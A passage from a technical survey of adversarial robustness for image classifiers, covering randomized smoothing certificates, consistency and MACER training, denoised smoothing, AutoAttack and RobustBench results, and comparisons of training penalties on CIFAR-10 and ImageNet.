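5. That share is above one half whenever ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other network that fits the known fact keeps at least as many votes, so the radius holds for all of them.

For example, when σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the label still gets at least 61% of the votes after a perturbation of length 0.5.

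The proof assumes nothing about the network's architecture or training. The worst case it allows for could be a real network, so p alone can't prove a larger radius. For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary, so that distance can be worked out from how often noise flips the label. In the first section's example with 3,072 pixels, the score was 0.8, and noise with σ = 0.5 gives it a standard deviation of 0.277. About 99.8% of noisy copies therefore keep their label, which gives a radius of 1.44, exactly the ℓ2 distance to the boundary.

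The formula also gives a Lipschitz guarantee. As the image moves, Φ⁻¹ of a label's share of the votes changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, so the guarantee doesn't require bounding the network layer by layer.

### Counting votes

Nobody can compute the exact share of a neural network's votes that a label receives, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower bound p on that label's share, which holds with 99.9% confidence. If p is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

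A larger sample gives a larger radius for the same rate of agreement. With σ = 0.5, if 90 of 100 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.775 and the radius is 0.38. If 90,000 of 100,000 agree, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

With many classes, the procedure assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this certifies nothing when p is at most one half, while the full formula, which also uses the runner-up's share, can still certify a radius. If the winner has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, with σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18.

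Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, with a natural accuracy of 67%. The smoothed classifier's boundary error at that radius is therefore at most about 18%.

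### A guarantee for the vote, not the network

The theorem applies only to the majority vote, not to the network's answer on a single image. Suppose a network gives wrong labels in tiny specks scattered around an image, and 5% of the noisy copies land in one of them. Then p is 0.95, and with σ = 0.5 the vote has a certified radius of 0.82. But the nearest speck could be a thousandth of that distance away, and an adversary who found it would fool the network itself. Anyone who deploys the network without the vote therefore has no guarantee.

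Training on noise makes wrong answers rare around an image but does not remove them all. An attack on the network has to find only one of them, whereas an attack on the smoothed classifier's vote has to change the answers for about half of the noisy copies. Noise can therefore be useful in randomised smoothing even though stability training gave almost no robustness to PGD in the original TRADES experiments.

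### Penalising disagreement between noisy copies

A larger p gives a larger radius, so training should make the network's predictions consistent under noise. Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images with their correct labels. Jeong and Shin (2020) added a penalty on changes in the network's output in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*.

They started from a version of the identity in the first section, in which certified error is natural error plus the fraction of images that the classifier labels correctly but cannot certify at radius ε. The second term includes only images whose majority share is below Φ(ε/σ), which is 0.84 for σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5. If the network gave the same output for every noisy copy of each image, every majority share would be 1 and the second term would be zero.

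Let q(x + δ) be the network's class probabilities for a noisy copy, and q̄(x) their average over the noise. Training minimises the average over images and noise of

cross-entropy of q(x + δ) with the true label + β × cross-entropy of q(x + δ) with q̄(x)

Two noisy copies per image are enough to estimate the penalty, with no search for a worst perturbation. Suppose the copies give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), which average to (0.7, 0.3). The penalty is 0.73, of which 0.12 comes from disagreement and 0.61 from the entropy of the average. It would be 0.61 if both copies gave (0.7, 0.3) and 0.33 if both gave (0.9, 0.1), so both agreement and confidence lower the penalty. Jeong and Shin also tried the KL divergence and the squared error, which measure only disagreement, and found that large weights on these terms often pushed the outputs too close to uniform.

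Stability training, which Bai Li's group had proposed for smoothed classifiers, looks similar but computes its ordinary loss on the unaltered image. It trains the network to perform well on both unaltered and noisy images, although the vote uses only noisy copies.

MACER, from Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, maximises the certified radius directly. Its objective is

ordinary loss + weight × max(0, target radius − certified radius), with the second term only for correctly classified images

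MACER resembles MMA training but uses a certified radius in place of an estimated boundary distance. Vote counts provide no usable gradient, so MACER averages the network's probabilities over 16 noisy copies. The cut-off at the target radius also keeps training stable, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as p approaches 1.

Jeong and Shin compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 and σ = 0.5. The table also includes SmoothAdv, which applies adversarial training to a differentiable version of the smoothed classifier, in the version with the best-tuned settings:

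| Training method | Natural accuracy | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1.0 | Certified, radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% |
| Stability training | 60.6% | 41.4% | 23.9% | 9.6% |
| MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% |
| Consistency, β = 10 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% |
| Consistency, β = 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% |

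With β = 10, the consistency penalty lowered natural accuracy by 0.9 points and reduced the share of correct but uncertified images at radius 0.5 from 22.9% to 13.9%. Stability training gained little at large radii and lost accuracy at small ones. Consistency training beat MACER by only one to three points, but it was also faster, taking 8.7 hours with β = 20, compared with 14.1 for MACER, 23.1 for SmoothAdv and 4.6 for training on noisy images alone.

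Zhai and colleagues had reported somewhat higher figures for MACER, such as 53% at radius 0.5. Jeong and Shin traced the difference to the test sample, since the earlier figures came from 500 consecutive images and their own came from the full test set.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the consistency penalty raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 29% to 37% and lowered natural accuracy from 57% to 54%.

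### Gains on easy images

Much of this progress came from images that were already easy. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compared the distribution of p under several training methods. The consistency penalty and its rivals produced more images with p near 1 than training on noisy images alone did, but also more with p near 0. For the consistency penalty, one likely reason is that its target is the network's own average output. When most noisy copies of an image get the wrong label, the penalty pulls the rest towards that label too.

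Many papers rank methods by their average certified radius, which favours this pattern. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the radius as raising it from 0.5 to 0.78. An image with p below one half adds nothing, so a small improvement on it doesn't change the average. Sun and colleagues set a new record for the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 by discarding the hard images partway through training, giving more weight to the easy ones and pushing their p even closer to 1.

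GAIRAT and MAIL concentrate training on the images that are easiest to attack, whereas certified training has mostly moved towards favouring images that are harder to attack. Certified accuracy at small radii is therefore more informative than the average certified radius for anyone concerned with inputs near the boundary.

### Denoising before the vote

A classifier can label noisy images more accurately if another model first removes the noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) placed a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The certificate remains valid because the theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together as one network.

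*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. The method selects the diffusion stage whose noise level matches σ, removes the noise in a single step and classifies the result. This gave more accurate classifications than the usual gradual process, probably because each extra step adds fresh noise and adds detail that was not in the original image.

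Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, address the errors that the denoiser leaves behind. They search for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising, then train the classifier on the resulting images. This method returns to adversarial training, but searches over the noise rather than the image.

These are certified accuracies on ImageNet, with each method using its best noise level for each radius:

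| Method | Natural accuracy at the setting for radius 0.5 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only (2019) | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| MACER (2020) | 68% | 57% | 43% | 25% | 14% |
| One-step diffusion denoiser (2022) | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Denoiser and adversarial noise (2025) | 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The diffusion methods use much larger models and extra training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of denoising. The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so the 74% figure has a standard error of about four percentage points.

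On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 65.5% at radius 0.5 and 35.5% at radius 1.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues, using a smaller classifier and 500 test images, reached 62.8% and 46.6% at the same radii. Denoising therefore helped most at small radii in 2022, and the later training method extended the gain to larger radii.

A classifier can certify most images but give many of them very small radii. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) tested plain Gaussian smoothing on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,021 newer images in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. About 87% of the images had a certified radius above zero, but the median was 0.25, and the classifier was correct with a radius above 0.5 for 24% of the images.

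### What the guarantee costs

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An adversary can also force abstentions by bringing the vote close to a tie with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius.

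In their 2026 paper on detecting adversarial inputs, Zhang and colleagues consider smoothing too slow for real-time use. Their detectors ran 9 to 20 times faster on ImageNet, but they reject suspicious images, including some unaltered ones, instead of classifying them. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast by replacing the network with a linear approximation around each image. The reliability of these faster certificates depends on how well the approximation's error is controlled, whereas Cohen and colleagues' proof needs no such approximation.

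More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, natural accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. Beyond some level, more noise stops increasing the radius. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that a class occupying a small or narrow region eventually loses the vote everywhere, because most noisy copies land outside it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to avoid using a single noise level for all images. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing certifies only small perturbations and lowers accuracy on unaltered images, even with diffusion denoisers.

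The guarantee is also weaker when the adversary's changes are bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. Changing each of d pixel values by ε gives a change with ℓ2 length ε√d, so dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d gives the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius. For CIFAR-10, the radius of 0.64 from the first example becomes 2.9/255. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, a radius of 0.5 becomes a third of one brightness step (1/255).

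Changing the shape of the noise does not stop the certifiable ℓ∞ radius from shrinking as the input dimension d grows. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved for a wide class of noise distributions that the largest such radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reached a similar limit for any method that uses only the share of correct votes. Larger images can partly compensate because they remain recognisable under more noise.

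A certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Jeong and Shin's network with β = 20 and σ = 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 21.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, so at least about a fifth of its answers are correct and safe from any such change. TRADES networks keep an accuracy close to 50% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The true difference in robustness may be much smaller than 29 points, because certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound.

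## The penalties compared under the same attacks, data and networks

Many recent papers on robust training report accuracy under AutoAttack, so it is the best available measure for comparing penalties. Like any attack, it gives an upper limit on robust accuracy and a lower limit on boundary error. How tight these limits are depends on the four attacks Croce and Hein included.

### The attacks in AutoAttack

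- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is a form of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. When the loss stops rising, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.
- Targeted Auto-PGD runs the same search towards one wrong class at a time, with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
- Targeted FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the nearest boundary point instead of the highest loss, and succeeds if that point lies within the radius.
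- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that raise the loss.

The untargeted DLR loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 6, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the ratio is (6 − 4) / (6 − 1) = 0.4. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ratio at 0.4, so the rescaling that exposed GAIRAT would not affect this loss.

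An image counts as robust only if it keeps its label under all four attacks in AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Fixed settings also prevent researchers from choosing a weak step size when they test their own defence.

Small departures from the standard test can change measured accuracy as much as a new training method does. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits the FAB attack, which it describes as ineffective against the networks it studies, and uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the official ones, roughly the gain that Cui and colleagues reported for their new penalty.

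PGD alone can rank networks in the wrong order. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack for published ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images and a radius of 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. One convolutional network was more accurate than a small transformer under PGD (48.4% versus 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% versus 43.1%).

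### Measuring distance instead of counting failures

AutoAttack estimates boundary error at one radius. A minimum-distance attack, such as DeepFool or FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's predicted label, so its results can be used to estimate boundary error at every radius.

Suppose a network classifies ten images correctly and the attack finds label changes at distances of 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 20, in units of 1/255. Boundary error is then at least 20% at a radius of 2/255, 50% at 8/255 and 80% at 12/255.

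Two networks can have the same boundary error at 8/255 even if the vulnerable images lie 1/255 from the boundary in one network and 7/255 in the other. A single radius is therefore a poor test of MMA training, which aims to increase the average distance to the boundary. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines minimum-distance attacks into ensembles, much as AutoAttack combines attacks at a fixed radius.

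### RobustBench and the leading results

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It accepts only networks that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same image and run no optimisation while classifying. These rules exclude many of the defences in which Athalye and colleagues found gradient masking. Croce and colleagues also invite outside groups to attack the listed networks with methods designed for each one, so that new defences aren't merely tailored to AutoAttack.

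*VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard for the ℓ∞ norm and 30 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the latest results.

Wu, Song and colleagues reported the highest CIFAR-10 figures here in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), after training a large vision transformer, ViT-L/2, with TRADES and millions of generated images. In *MeanSparse* (2024), Amini's group reported one of the strongest ImageNet results, 78.80% natural and 62.12% robust accuracy for a Swin-L transformer. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the internal activations of an already adversarially trained network, so it is not an output-change penalty.

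| Data and radius | Network | Natural error | Robust error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | ViT-L/2, TRADES | 4.2% | 25.0% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | ViT-L/2, TRADES | 3.0% | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | ViT-L/2, TRADES | 17.6% | 55.9% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L, MeanSparse | 21.2% | 37.9% | 16.7% |

Wu and colleagues measured the ViT-L/2 results themselves. As of June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network from Bartoldson's group, first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. That network's robust accuracy is about 74%, a point below ViT-L/2's 74.97%.

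Boundary error is lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't mean that ImageNet images are easier to protect, because the perturbation radius is half as large and natural error is five times as high.

### The penalties side by side

No published test covers all the penalties with the same network and training recipe, so the last column below gives AutoAttack accuracy only for the methods that Wang, Liu and colleagues compared using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A dash marks the other methods.

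| Method | What it compares | How it finds the perturbation | Labels needed for the penalty | Extra cost per update | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (no penalty) | Perturbed output with the true label | PGD against the label | Not applicable | One gradient per PGD step | 44.9% |
| VAT | Class probabilities | One gradient step on the KL divergence | No | Two backward passes | – |
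| CURE | Loss gradients at two points | Fixed step along the gradient's sign | Yes | Two backward passes | – |
| LLR | Loss with its linear prediction | A few PGD steps on the prediction error | Yes | Search steps and a gradient term | – |
| ALP | Class scores | PGD against the label | Only for the search | One gradient per PGD step | – |
| TRADES | Class probabilities | Ten PGD steps on the KL divergence | No | Ten gradients | 48.1% |
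| MART | Class probabilities, weighted by error | PGD against the label | Yes | Usually ten gradients | 48.4% |

In this comparison, TRADES and MART improve robust accuracy over adversarial training by 3.2 and 3.5 points, respectively. Later variants such as AR-AT and RAAT differ from their closest baselines by little more than a point.

RobustBench lists other penalties, but on different networks, so its entries can't rank them. They do show which published results held up under a stronger attack. LLR's accuracy was 52.81% under Qin and colleagues' all-class attack and 52.84% under AutoAttack. The published TRADES network's accuracy fell from 56.43% under 1,000 steps of PGD to 53.08% under AutoAttack, which raises its boundary error from 28.5% to 31.8%.

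Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, provide another comparison on a ResNet-18. It includes AWP, the weight perturbation that Cui and colleagues also used:

| Training method | Natural accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Boundary error from AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.41% | 52.77% | 47.1% | 35.3% |
| TRADES | 82.89% | 53.81% | 48.6% | 34.3% |
| TRADES and AWP | 82.30% | 56.18% | 51.7% | 30.6% |

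In this comparison, TRADES gains only 1.5 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training, while perturbing the weights with AWP adds another 3.1.

### Training settings

Training settings can matter more than the choice of penalty. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), by Pang's group, found that these settings were highly inconsistent across published work. A slightly different weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, could reduce robust accuracy by more than seven points. That is larger than any difference between penalties in the two ResNet-18 comparisons above.

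The early leaderboard entries fit this finding. Mądry and colleagues' original network had an AutoAttack accuracy of 44.04%. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reached 53.42%, slightly above the published TRADES network, by stopping adversarial training before robustness to new images declined. Its network was twice as wide, however, so stopping early may not explain the whole difference.

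### Added images and larger networks

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carmon's group, added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10, with labels predicted by an ordinary classifier, and trained with the TRADES penalty. On RobustBench, the resulting network has a natural accuracy of 89.69% and a robust accuracy of 59.53%, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for the original TRADES network. Boundary error fell only from 31.8% to 30.2%, so about three quarters of the 6.5-point gain in robust accuracy came from fewer natural errors. The network trained with the extra images was more accurate despite having fewer layers.

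*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), by Gowal's group, allows a closer comparison of data and size. The two numbers in each network's name are its depth and width:

| Network | Additional images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-20 | No | 85.64% | 56.82% | 28.8% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | No | 85.29% | 57.14% | 28.2% |
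| WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 89.48% | 62.76% | 26.7% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.2% |

The added images raised the WideResNet-70-16's robust accuracy by 8.7 points. With those images, the largest network scored 3.1 points higher than the smallest. Without them, the two large networks were almost equally robust. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that robustness around the training images often doesn't extend to new ones, since a larger network can't easily make up for a shortage of data.

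Generated images can replace most of the real ones in training. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, with varying proportions of generated images and measured robustness with 40-step PGD. With only the real CIFAR-10 images, natural accuracy was 77.16% and robust accuracy 56.85%. With 90% generated images, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Boundary error hardly changed, from 20.3% to 20.6%, so the 17-point gain in robust accuracy came entirely from classifying more unaltered images correctly.

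Training for longer helped about as much as enlarging the network. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 had an AutoAttack accuracy of 71.31%, compared with 72.17% for the larger ViT-L/2. ViT-B/2 reached 72.52% after 6,000 epochs, and ViT-L/2 reached 74.97% after 10,000. Wu and colleagues tested whether their new optimiser explained the gain over convolutional networks by using it on a WideResNet-28-10. It raised robust accuracy by only 0.11 percentage points.

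*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which reported the WideResNet-94-16 result, fitted formulas for how robustness depends on network size, data quantity and data quality. These formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. A small study with people found a similar limit, because some attacked images no longer clearly showed the original object. Part of the measured error that remains at 8/255 may therefore come from the changed labels that Tramèr and colleagues described.

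### Wider networks need a different penalty weight

A network with greater capacity may also need a different penalty weight. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Boxi Wu et al., 2021) separates natural accuracy from perturbation stability, the share of inputs whose predicted label doesn't change anywhere within the perturbation radius. At a fixed penalty weight, wider networks had higher natural accuracy but lower perturbation stability. They needed a larger weight to benefit fully from the added width.

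Robust accuracy can fall even when natural accuracy rises. For example, if a narrow network labels 84% of images correctly and an attack flips 38% of those answers, its robust accuracy is 52.1%. A wider network that labels 86% correctly but loses 41% of those answers would have a robust accuracy of only 50.7%. Boxi Wu's group linked the lower stability of wider networks to larger local Lipschitz constants, which let the output change faster in response to small changes in an image.

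The rule may not extend to other architectures. For the ViT-B/2 trained on mostly generated images, raising the TRADES weight had these effects:

| Penalty weight β | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.21% | 71.22% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 23.0% |
| 4 | 94.07% | 71.06% | 23.0% |
| 5 | 93.39% | 70.98% | 22.4% |
| 6 | 93.07% | 70.69% | 22.4% |

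The best weight was 3, while earlier work had found 5 best for WideResNets. Raising the weight above 3 still reduced boundary error slightly but increased natural error by more. Using the same weight for every network can therefore favour one architecture, and a comparison of penalties should tune each penalty's weight.

### Why boundary error can mislead

A network may have a lower boundary error only because it classifies fewer images correctly without an attack. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues compared their ViT-L/2 with the previous leading network. Natural accuracy rose from 75.22% to 82.45% and robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.07%, but boundary error also rose, from 32.6% to 38.4%. An attack flips 47% of the newer network's correct answers, compared with 43% for the previous one, so someone relying on a particular correct answer would be slightly worse off with the newer network.

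Boundary error also depends on the norm, even for a single network. Jin and colleagues list results for a CIFAR-10 network that another group trained against three norms at once. The network had a natural accuracy of 86.3%, and its boundary error was 13.0% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255, 21.4% for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, and 27.2% for ℓ1 changes of up to 12. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes.

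The choice of radius can matter even more. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the AutoAttack accuracy of ResNet-18 networks with ten-step adversarial training falls from 46.95% at a radius of 8/255 to 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The training radius probably changed along with the test radius. The last accuracy is barely above the 10% that a constant classifier would score.

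Weak attacks can miss nearly all of the boundary error. Teymourian and colleagues describe catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained with one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step ones. Accuracy under FGSM can then exceed accuracy on unaltered images while accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero. In one such network, FGSM accuracy dropped sharply at a radius of 2/255 but was high at 6/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because a larger radius allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the rise shows that the attack overshot adversarial examples closer to the image.

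### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

Boundary error is a worst-case measure, whereas probabilistic robustness is the probability that a classifier still predicts the correct label after a random perturbation. Probabilistic robustness is better suited to accidental noise than to an adversary who searches for failures, and it depends on the chosen noise distribution.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, trained networks for this measure. Their method, PAT, adds random noise to the gradient steps of its search, which favours perturbations that are both short and harmful. They compared it with several penalties on the same networks and data. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the last two columns give probabilistic robustness at two scales of Gaussian noise:

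| Training method | Natural accuracy | Carlini–Wagner attack, 20 steps | Noise scale 0.1 | Noise scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| FGSM | 87.16% | 0.05% | 88.88% | 59.91% |
| Adversarial training | 82.00% | 44.94% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| ALP | 81.24% | 45.56% | 95.36% | 77.94% |
| TRADES | 79.62% | 45.91% | 94.33% | 77.33% |
| MART | 78.56% | 47.02% | 94.26% | 78.29% |
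| PAT | 82.44% | 30.51% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

PAT does best under noise but much worse than the other multi-step methods under attack. Its boundary error at 8/255 is at least 51.9%, compared with 37.1% for adversarial training. The contrast is even clearer for the FGSM network, which keeps most of its labels under moderate noise but can lose almost all of them under attack.

The noise figures can't be shares of all the test images, because at a noise scale of 0.1 six of the seven figures exceed natural accuracy. They probably cover only images that the network labels correctly, so each method would be tested on a slightly different set. The small differences between ALP, TRADES and MART under attack are provisional, because the comparison doesn't include AutoAttack and 20-step attacks have overstated ALP's robustness before.

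Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir justify their method with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They write it with a KL divergence, but it simplifies to a limit on the probability of a flip:

probability that noise flips the label ≤ average loss under noise / lowest loss at which a mistake can occur

The inequality holds because every flip contributes at least the minimum loss of a flipped label to the average. With cross-entropy, a mistake has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, so if the average loss under noise is 0.07, the label can flip in at most about 10% of cases.

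The tightest version of this bound leads to ordinary training on noisy images. PAT's adversarial search optimises a looser version, so the theorem doesn't explain why the search should work better than plain noise.

PAT also gives less weight to perturbed images with a high loss, multiplying each image's influence by exp(−0.001 × loss). An image with a loss of 5 therefore has only 0.5% less weight than one with zero loss. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir credit this weighting with raising probabilistic robustness from 63.98% to 67.12% for a WideResNet-50-2 on CIFAR-100 at a noise scale of 0.2. On a ResNet-18 with the same data and noise, robustness fell from 59.83% to 59.78%. Such nearly uniform weights are unlikely to produce a three-point gain, and variation between training runs is a more plausible explanation.
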